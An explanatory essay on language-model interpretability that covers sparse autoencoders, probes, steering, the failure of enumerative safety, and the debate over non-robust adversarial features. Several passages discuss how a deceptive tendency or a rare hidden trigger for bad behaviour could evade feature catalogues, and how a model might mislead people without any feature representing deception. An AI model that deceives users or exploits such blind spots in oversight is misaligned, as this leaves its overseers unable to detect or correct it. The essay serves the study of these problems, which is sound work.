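# Which internal features of a language model matter to people, and how to tell them from incidental ones

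## What a feature is, and four questions to ask of one

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until its predictions are good, so nobody writes the rules it follows. The trained network computes its predictions through long chains of arithmetic with unlabeled intermediate results. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those results represent, usually by explaining them in terms of features. A feature is a property, such as "this text is in French" or "a bracket is still open", that a researcher can find in the numbers inside the model. A large model has many features, and researchers disagree about which are worth explaining.

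### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn text into predictions in much the same way. The model splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a large table. In Pythia-70M, a small model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), each list has 512 numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. For each token, the attention block computes a weight for every earlier position and brings in a mixture of information from those positions in those proportions. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains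 this block as a kind of memory lookup, in which certain patterns in the list cause the block to write certain new contents.

Each block adds its output to the list it receives rather than overwriting it, so a list x becomes m = x + attention(x), and m then becomes m + feedforward(m). These equations come from *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out a rescaling step for simplicity. The running total is called the residual stream, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a shared memory where different parts of the network store and fetch information. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's list by one more matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities.

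An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In the text "The cat sat on the", the list for the last "the" starts out, before the first layer, as little more than the embedding table's entry for that word. Over the next ten layers, attention brings in information from earlier words and the feed-forward blocks process it. The list may then carry traces of the cat, of the sitting, and of the fact that a noun should come next, which interpretability researchers try to find.

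### Features as directions

Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and 512 numbers fix a point in a space with 512 dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space if the activation lies further along it the more strongly the text has the property. When several features are present, their directions add up:

activation = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a direction and each z is the strength of one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the strengths can depend on the text in complicated ways. Only the step from features to activation is a plain sum. Early evidence for this idea came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". This arithmetic is less reliable than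 the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies on some tests and under 30% on a larger one.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks store features as directions. The strong version covers every feature a network uses, but there are counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, which no single direction can capture. The weak version covers only some features, and Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, since a defender can always reply that a failed case isn't one of the features it covers. They ask instead for claims about one named feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of data. Their survey shows why the choice of feature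 matters with the example of a small GPT model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Simple classifiers using the model's activations correctly identified discs as black or white 62–75% of the time, but accuracy reached 99% when the researchers had them identify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead.

A model uses superposition when it stores more features in an activation than the activation has numbers. In 512 dimensions, only 512 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that had to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were rarely absent, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spread out like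 the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another, so when one is present, its neighbours appear faintly present too. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) showed in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k out of m possible features are present in any one text, linear classifiers can recover every feature to within a fixed error from a number of neurons proportional to k² log m, and that the number can't be much smaller. So m can be enormous, provided that few features are present at once.

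Single neurons are a poor guide for the same reason. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input, but that includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which is how Ferrando and colleagues use the word. Elhage and colleagues thought this too narrow, because a protein-folding network might rely on a chemical structure that people do not at first understand. They leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that it was slightly circular. A looser usage counts any property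 of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the activations represent, whether or not people have a word for it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are in superposition, they have directions, but nobody has a list of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to propose one. It takes an activation x, turns it into a much longer list a in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

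encoder: a = ReLU(Ex + b)

decoder: x̂ = Da + c

training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and all four are learned during training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry of a, called a latent, is either zero (off) or positive (on to some degree). Zhang and colleagues report that there are typically 16 to 128 times as many latents as entries in the activation. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the rebuilt activation x̂ when that latent is on.

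The loss is the quantity that training minimizes. Its first term, the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², is the reconstruction error, which is zero when the copy is perfect. The other term is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' values times a number λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ leaves fewer latents on and makes the copy cruder. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy activations in endless ways, most of them meaningless. If training minimized only the penalty, every latent would switch off. Some SAEs keep only the K largest latents instead of using the penalty, a variant that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call common in recent work.

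Each latent is meant to match one feature of the model, but the loss does not guarantee this. Suppose an activation is (4, 3). Two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild it exactly with the values 4 and 3, at a penalty of 7λ. A single latent with direction (0.8, 0.6) also rebuilds it exactly, with the value 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If this combination occurs often, training will favour the single latent, even where a person would have named two properties. For related reasons, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, doubt that sparsity is a good proxy for interpretability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats latents as candidate features whose meaning and causal role still need to be checked.

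That causal check is necessary because both parts of the loss concern only the activation. As Bricken and colleagues note, SAE training does not consider how a latent's direction affects the model's output. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for something that the rest of the model does not use.

### Probes, ablation and steering

Researchers use a probe to look for a concept they already have in mind. To find out whether a model's activations encode the sentiment of film reviews, a researcher labels a few thousand reviews as positive or negative, runs them through the model, collects the activations at some layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from them. The classifier is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. If it does well on reviews it wasn't trained on, the activations encode sentiment.

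Ablation and steering change the activation instead of reading it. In ablation, the researcher removes a feature by setting its strength to zero or to its average. The researcher then runs the remaining layers as usual and compares the output with that of an untouched run. In steering, the researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of the feature's direction. The best-known case is a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in one of its Claude models. They turned it up and made a chatbot that always worked the bridge into its replies, as Peng and colleagues recount. Both methods can push an activation to values that ordinary text would not produce, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that the model may then behave in unusual ways.

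The direction a probe uses to read a feature can also differ from the direction the model uses to write it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a feature for cats and a feature for happiness. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that "cat" adds multiples of (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds multiples of (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat = 2 and happy = 1 then has the activation (2.6, 0.8). A probe for "cat" with weights (1, 0) returns 2.6, which is too high because it includes 0.6 from "happy". Weights of (1, −0.75) return the correct value, 2. But a researcher who wants to steer towards cats should add (1, 0), because adding (1, −0.75) would also lower the happiness.

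### Encoded, used, and of interest

A model can encode information without using it to compute its output. Suppose a small model's activation has only two numbers, which are (3, 2) for some text. The model computes its output with weights (1, 0), which gives 1 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 3. Say the second number is how many people the text mentions. A probe with weights (0, 1) recovers that count perfectly for any text, but changing the 2 to 0 or 500 leaves the output at 3. Changing the 3 to 0 lowers the output to 0, and adding 4 to the 3 raises the output to 7.

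The problem is worse if the two numbers rise together in all the researcher's texts: (3, 2), (6, 4), (9, 6). Multiplying the idle number by 1.5 now predicts the output exactly, though the idle number still has no influence on it. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to suggest hypotheses about what a model uses, and then confirm those hypotheses with interventions or other methods. Lee and colleagues find that writers on linear representation often conflate prediction with influence. Some researchers separate the two by definition. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) define a feature's representation as the part of the model's activity that can be predicted from the feature's value, and explicitly do not require the model's behaviour to depend on it.

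So there are four questions to ask of any feature, and a yes to one of them seldom settles the others.

Is the pattern in the data? We can answer this from the texts alone, without a model. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function that gives each text a number, so whether a text is a question would be a feature even if no language model existed. A feature is predictive if it helps predict the target, such as the next word.

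Does the model encode it? Probes and SAEs bear on this.

Does the model use the feature? Ablation and steering provide evidence, but the answer holds only for the outputs and texts tested. The little model didn't use the 2, but it would have if it had another output with weights (0, 1).

Does it matter to people? No measurement on the model can answer that without some account of what people want to know.

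The answers combine in several ways. The cases in the table are imaginary except for the apostrophe feature, which Cunningham and colleagues found with an SAE. Ablating it mainly lowered the next-token score for the "s" in "let's".

| Feature | In the data? | Encoded? | Used? | Of interest to people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first letters of a poem's lines spell a name, and the model has no trace of it | Yes | No | No | Yes, to the poem's readers |
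| An apostrophe has just appeared, so "s" is likely | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The last word has an even number of letters, and nothing later depends on it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The sex of a job applicant, when ablating it leaves the model's score for the cover letter unchanged | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, very much |
| The sex of a job applicant, when ablating it changes the score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, very much |
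| A blend of comma spacing and word length that helps to predict the next word and has no name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The last column is the most difficult because "matters" can mean at least two things. A feature is human-meaningful if it matches a concept that people have or can learn. It is relevant if it bears on a stated question about the model; otherwise it is incidental to that question, however strongly the model encodes or uses it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring model treats men and women alike. The feature "this text is about cats" is human-meaningful but incidental to the auditor's question. The unnamed blend of commas and word lengths could be relevant to it, if women's letters happened to have more of that blend.

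The applicant's sex is a hard case because the model encodes it but doesn't use it. One auditor would drop it from the list because it changes no score. Another would keep it because the model may start using it on different letters or after further training. The two auditors could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the feature matters.

There are four main views on which features matter. The first is that researchers should try to explain every feature, because one that nobody thought to look for could be dangerous. The second is that some features help with prediction without matching any human concept, so a search guided by human concepts will miss them. The third, stricter view is that only the features a model uses matter, even if a probe can read others from its activations. The fourth is that whether a feature matters depends only on the purpose of the study.

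## The view that every feature should be explained

The case for explaining every feature rests on the difficulty of proving that something is absent. One example is enough to prove that a model has a mechanism for deceiving its users, but to prove that it has none, researchers have to rule out every place where one could be. A single unexplained feature leaves the question open. Ordinary testing doesn't settle it either. Machine learning usually measures average performance over a sample of inputs, as Olah points out in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), while a promise such as "this model will never lie" covers inputs that nobody has tried.

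In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed a way round this, which was to list every feature in a model. Researchers could then make claims about all the features, and might find dangers that nobody had thought of. Elhage and colleagues expected the list to include a feature for deception, since a model of the world has to represent bad behaviour too. They hoped to make the narrower claim that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a step of the computation.

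Looking only for a suspected feature takes less work, but it is easy to get wrong. Olah gives the example of an image model that has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes one layer before its dog-head detector. A probe for dog heads will succeed at that earlier layer, and the researcher will report a feature that the model has not yet computed.

Such a search also misses features nobody thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on one small model and found latents for base64, a way of writing any computer file as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one base64 latent, while the SAE with 4,096 had three. One of the three activated mostly on letters and another on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule, and a researcher might have dismissed it as noise. It turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode ordinary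 text. The feature is harmless, but nobody could have known that before it was explained.

### Enumerative safety, 2022 to 2024

Elhage and colleagues called this aim enumerative safety. Its main statements are no longer current, and even at the time its supporters presented it as a hope. Olah described a complete set of features as something "to enumerate over" that might stand in for all of a model's behaviour, but he called the idea vague and highly speculative. Cunningham and colleagues called it an "ambitious dream" to list every feature, explain the model's computations in terms of those features, and use both to guarantee that the model won't behave dangerously. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes Olah's research programme as an attempt to open the black box and "understand all its pieces".

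Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealized set of "true features", which an SAE of unlimited size would find. The latents of a smaller SAE would summarize the same features more coarsely. If so, making SAEs larger would bring them closer to a complete set of features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) then scaled up this work in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model at the time. They found latents for famous people, errors in code, flattery and deception. The model could name every London borough when asked, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. About 65% of that SAE's latents never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

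Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it occurred in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with roughly a billion working latents. Rare features are therefore the last to be found, and a hidden trigger for bad behaviour could well be rare, so an incomplete search could miss it. The team thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of all the features. Finding the rest, in every layer, would take far more computation than training the model did, which they said would not be tenable without much more efficient methods.

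The researchers also did not read through their list of features, because it was too long. Instead, they searched it using prompts on topics of interest. The laboratories later turned to narrower aims, and Suzuki and Wang (2026) observe in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that existing methods are not designed to explain all of a large system's behaviour.

### What a complete catalogue assumes

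Even with enough computing power to list every direction, the list would completely describe the model only if two assumptions held. The first is that everything the model computes with is a direction, which is the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. The second is that each direction has a single meaning, such as "Arabic text", that a person could state without reference to the rest of the model. Together, these assumptions make up the strong feature hypothesis.

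Even if every feature is a direction, the assumption about meaning can fail, because a feature can be discrete, orderly and important to the model's output without matching any human concept. For example, many computer programs repeat a step a fixed number of times and use a counter to track the repetitions. If a language model had such a counter, the counter could have its own direction, and the model's output could depend on it, but it would match nothing in the text. A researcher who collected the passages where the counter was highest might find nothing in common among them, and would understand the counter only after working out the procedure it belonged to.

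Even familiar concepts have no natural division into features. "Dog" could be one feature, a sum of breeds, or a mixture of "animal", "pet" and "barks", and no fact about the world determines which of these belongs on the list of features to explain.

The assumption that everything is a direction can fail in a way that matters more for safety, because a system can behave as if it had a goal without representing that goal anywhere. A chess program may score one move higher than another because it has searched millions of positions, but no number inside the program represents the reasons. Bacteria behave in ways that tend to multiply their descendants, but nothing in a bacterium represents that goal. A language model might likewise mislead people through the combined effect of many small habits, none of which is about deception. A complete and accurate catalogue of its features could then include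 deception only as a subject in entries such as crime novels, with no entry for the model's own tendency to mislead.

Looking for features is still useful, because models represent many concepts as directions. Only the guarantee depends on the strong feature hypothesis, so a researcher who finds a dangerous direction has learned something even if the hypothesis is false.

### Different sizes give different lists

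If Bricken and colleagues' conjecture is right, larger SAEs should come closer to one true list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they used a method called stitching. They added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same activations, then checked how well the smaller SAE reconstructed those activations. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, and if it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and was now counting it twice. Comparing SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, trained on the small model GPT-2, they classed 657 of the larger one's latents as new. One of these responded to the phrase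 "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar latent.

Larger lists do fill gaps, which fits the conjecture. But their latents may not be atomic, because the sparsity penalty can favour latents that merge several properties, and a larger SAE has room for more of these. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to cover them, but a larger SAE may learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", without adding any information. In the extreme, an SAE with a separate latent for every activation in its training data could reproduce them all perfectly without explaining any of them.

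Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations of this kind by training a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a first one. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 units. The direction for Albert Einstein was rebuilt from units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's units picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

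That is good evidence that many latents are compounds, but weaker evidence that the parts are the real units. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so the list of parts leaves out much of what distinguishes Einstein. The study also covered just two fairly small models and no very large SAEs, and Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist. But some of what SAEs find is reproducible, at least between near-identical models. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs trained on two models that differed only in their random starting points. The typical latent in one had a close counterpart in the other, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

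Several different lists of features might each be complete. A list that has "blue square" in place of "blue" and "square", for example, loses nothing. A supporter of the catalogue could therefore reply that safety requires only one complete list. But a list of smaller units may have no entry for Einstein, only entries for a scientist, a German and a celebrity. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about New York City, which a model could pick out by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". A dangerous idea could be present in the same way, as a combination of entries that each look harmless. To find it, researchers would also have to consider which entries occur together, and there are vastly more combinations than entries.

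### What the list leaves out

Every SAE also leaves a remainder, the part of the activation that its latents don't reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so a catalogue of their latents would leave out up to 35%. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This means, roughly, that its uncertainty about the next token went from that of a choice among 25 equally likely tokens to a choice among 40, so the lost part had been helping the model predict text.

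Larger SAEs shrink the remainder, but with diminishing returns. In Leask and colleagues' series for GPT-2, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. The first doubling cut the error by 0.50 and the last by 0.07. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty instead and found a smooth trade-off between the number of active latents and the error, with no bend that would mark a correct setting. They took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is the right one.

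A small unexplained remainder might be tolerable if it also had little effect on the output. With the largest of the GPT-2 SAEs, the model kept 98% of its predictive performance, on a scale where wiping the activations counts as 0% and leaving them alone as 100%. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that a high score like this can hide a large loss of structure. Most tokens are easy to predict, so a very capable model might lose 95% of its circuits and still get the common cases roughly right. The same drop in performance would then mean far more lost structure in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. This is a thought experiment, but it concerns circuits that rarely affect the next word, which are the ones a safety researcher would worry about.

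### Too long to read

Suzuki and Wang object to complete explanation on principle. They prove that four things cannot all hold at once: the task is complex, the model is good at it, the explanation matches the model's behaviour completely, and people can understand the explanation. Since nobody has a formula for "understandable", they use length instead, on the ground that nobody can understand an explanation too long to read. Their result, averaged over inputs X and correct outputs Y, is

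−log Q(Y|X) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(Y|X) + c

Q(Y|X) is the probability the model assigns to the correct output, so the first term is small when the model is good. |e| is the number of characters in the explanation of what the model does with X, and L is the largest number of bits needed to store one character. C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that turns X into Y, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model.

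The reasoning comes from data compression. Suzuki and Wang define a completely faithful explanation as one from which a fixed program can calculate the model's probabilities. Anyone with those probabilities can encode Y in about −log Q(Y|X) bits by giving likely outputs shorter codes. Together, the explanation and the code are enough to reproduce Y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that produces Y. If that program is very long and the model predicts Y well, the code is short, so the explanation must be long.

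How much this proves depends on C(Y|X), which nobody can realistically calculate. If it is only a little larger than the model's uncertainty, the inequality allows a short explanation. Suzuki and Wang reasonably hypothesize that it is much larger, because decades of work on shorter programs produced no good text generator before large models arrived.

Their arithmetic is easier to check. In their sense of "explain", a model's code and weights already explain its behaviour completely. A model with 7 billion weights, small by 2026 standards, has 56 billion bits of weights at 8 bits each, or 28 billion at 4 bits each. A person reading English day and night at 238 words a minute would take in about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, the weights would take 14 years to read at 8 bits each, or 7 years at 4 bits each, and the reader would not understand any of them.

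A catalogue of feature labels would be much shorter than a full description of the model's computation. If each of the 12 million working latents in Anthropic's largest SAE had a ten-word label, one person reading 238 words a minute would need about 8,400 hours, or four years of office work, to read them all, and a team could manage it. But those labels would cover only part of one layer, and they would describe when each latent activates, not what the model does with it. Adding that information for every layer, in full detail, would make the catalogue about as long as the full description.

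### Automated readers and partial lists

Olah anticipated that the sheer number of features would be a problem and hoped that they would fall into families. Some neurons in language models, for example, follow the pattern "token X in language Y", so one description covers many of them. People can understand a large database in the same way without reading all of it. Suzuki and Wang's inequality limits what such patterns can achieve, because it applies to the shortest faithful explanation, which already uses every regularity. Families would still help a reader find an entry.

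The other hope is to have language models do the reading. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, one model is given passages on which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. Another model uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one of their SAEs scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The negative score was for the description "actions performed by a subject or object", which led to predictions that tended to be lower where the latent was more active. The procedure used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are old now, and their successors should write better descriptions.

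Olah's main worry is whether to trust the model that does the auditing, and better labels would not settle that. If the auditing model shares the faults of the model under study, it may fail to detect them. Automation also does not reduce the remainder, since a machine can only label latents that the SAE has found.

A more modest reply is that an incomplete catalogue still narrows the search, and the evidence for this is better. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents that were active on prompts about a topic but not on similar prompts about something else, then used automatic labels to choose among them. For comparison, they computed directions straight from the same few examples. They could not interpret any of these directions, and in most cases could not steer the model with them, even where steering with the latents worked. Bricken and colleagues suggest starting with a small SAE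 to see the broad categories of behaviour, then using a larger one for the details. In their work, a single base64 latent in a smaller SAE split into three in a larger one.

So present methods have failed to list every feature, and there are reasons to doubt that a better method would deliver the guarantee. The argument about absence still holds. A researcher who has explained part of a model can report a dangerous feature found there but cannot report that the model has none, and calling the unexplained features unimportant does not change that. Broad searches without a hypothesis also remain useful, because they find features, like the one for encoded text, that nobody would have thought to look for.

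## The view that some useful features have no human meaning

Researchers could state the rule behind the puzzling base64 latent in a sentence once they had found it, but some features may be impossible to describe that way. Training doesn't measure whether a person could follow a model's predictions, so if a blend of forty faint properties predicts the next word better than any named property, training will favour the blend.

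The best-known evidence for this view dates from 2019 and comes from image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" and "truck".

### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it a gibbon after researchers add a pattern too faint for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the added pattern can alter a real property of the image that helps predict the class but is invisible to people. Most researchers had treated such errors as flaws in the network. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts the label equally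 well.

Their definitions cover a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if its expected agreement with the label is positive:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst small change δ that an adversary could make to each image:

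E[the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what this means when f is a weighted sum of pixel values. If no change can be larger than ε, then

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × (length of the weight vector ÷ s)

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum across the images. Take two features with weight vectors of length 1 and a usefulness of 0.6, and let ε be 0.05 (the numbers are made up). One measures how blue the picture is, which varies a lot, so s = 2 and its robust usefulness is 0.6 − 0.025 = 0.575. The other measures a faint texture that hardly varies, so s = 0.01 and its robust usefulness is 0.6 − 5 = −4.4. A change too small to see can make the texture point to the wrong class. Ordinary training takes no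 account of the difference, because it considers only the usefulness, which is 0.6 for both.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether such features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They then took each training image, say a dog, and changed its pixels very slightly until the network called it a cat. They labelled the result "cat", although a person would still see a dog. Finally, they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered pictures.

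In one version they chose each new label at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule under which every dog, for example, became a cat. The fixed rule is the harder test because everything visible in the training images is consistently matched with the wrong label. A network that learned what dogs look like would label every dog in the test a cat and score close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

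| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so the new networks had learned something true about cats from altered pictures of dogs. Under the fixed rule, they could only have learned it from the alterations, which people can't see.

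In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the invisible features by building images that kept mainly the properties used by a network they had trained to resist attack. Ordinary training on those images produced a network that was much harder to fool, though less accurate on ordinary pictures. They also found that the types of network that learned most from the relabelled images were most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the first network. We would expect this if different networks pick up the same faint patterns from the data.

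Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They propose changing training so that models rely on features people recognize.

### The replies in Distill

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published a set of replies, several of which tested the result with new experiments. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the small alterations might contain faint traces of visible features. He trained a simple classifier on ten provably robust features. With the random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so visible features explain a good part of that result. With the fixed rule, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh accepted that invisible features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the fixed-rule version.

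Another reply attributed the result to the labels. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly and ran it on the 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with their pixels unaltered, and labeled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on this set reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test. Wallace argued that the first network's mistakes carry information about what it has learned, and that the second network recovers some of it. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues described a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs. If it labels a horse in a field "frog", a second network can learn from that label that green suggests a frog, which is often true.

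This shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without any invisible features, but it doesn't explain the fixed-rule result, where the visible features mislead. Whatever passes from the first network to the second must also be useful on real pictures, or the second would fail the test.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for alterations that fooled one network while leaving the answers of ten others unchanged. In one setting, they fooled the target network 99.3% of the time. They fooled a freshly trained network only 1.7% of the time, whereas alterations made by the standard method fooled it 82.5% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with images altered in his way, the new network scored 2.8% on the ordinary test. It had learned from the visible content, and 70.8% of the time it gave a test image the wrong label that the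 rule had assigned to that class. So some adversarial examples exploit a quirk of one network and contain nothing worth learning. Even with the standard method, the new network did not always rely more on the invisible features. In another setting, it followed the visible content 40.4% of the time and gave the correct answer 23.7% of the time.

Nakkiran also called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, we can define another that has the same value on every real image but a different value on images very close to the real ones, so every dataset has "non-robust features". Goh found a related flaw: a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one also satisfies the definition. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that the definition needs work but replied that mixtures can't explain their result. Altering an image would flip only the useless part of the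 mixture, so a network trained under the fixed rule would associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail the test.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues said in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never meant to trace all adversarial examples to useful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival account. The narrower claim, that some patterns people can't see predict the class of ordinary pictures and that standard networks learn them, has held up well, at least for these image collections.

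### Noise, discovery or artefact

A pattern can predict something without being a fact about the objects in the pictures. Critics of the 2019 result tended to call the invisible features noise, while its defenders called them real patterns in the data. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner adds a third option, the artefact, which is a systematic, repeatable pattern that arises from the interaction between the world and the instrument or method used to study it.

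The Doppler effect is one of his examples. A passing train's horn seems to drop in pitch to a listener by the track, although the horn's own pitch is constant. This would mislead a naive listener, but once people understood the effect, they could use it to estimate how fast a weather system is approaching.

Buckner's other main example comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot accurately predicts where the jump is, but gives a false value for the signal there. Buckner imagines applying this method to a recording of a heartbeat. The overshoot might help someone measuring the heart rate, because it makes the sharp changes easier to find, but it could cause a dangerous mistake if someone used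 the voltage reading to set a pacemaker.

Whether an artefact is an error can depend on what it is used for, and using it safely requires knowing where it comes from. Buckner suggests asking first whether a feature predicts reliably, and then whether people can understand it. If they can't, the next question is whether it is an artefact or a pattern that only a different kind of perception could pick up. He gives the example of animals that have four types of colour receptor, where most people have three. Plumage that attracts a mate may look dull to us even though it really has colours we can't see.

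To separate artefacts from real patterns, he recommends looking for the same feature with several different methods. The finding that adversarial examples transfer between types of network is evidence of this sort, but it isn't very strong, because the networks were all image classifiers trained on similar data and could share an artefact.

Buckner also asks why we should trust the features that come naturally to us. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped human perception to pick out features that helped our ancestors survive. That gives us some reason to trust familiar features, but no reason to think unfamiliar ones are useless. Quine himself expected maturing sciences to gradually abandon everyday judgments of similarity and keep whatever predicts best.

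### Success that nobody understands

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious movements. Machine learning researchers use the name for a network that gets the right answers from some quirk of its data and fails when the quirk is missing. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which a network trained on a large, poorly understood dataset might base its predictions on features that hold up well on new data but that no person has a concept for and the network couldn't explain. Boge calls this the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, because prediction would have advanced further than understanding.

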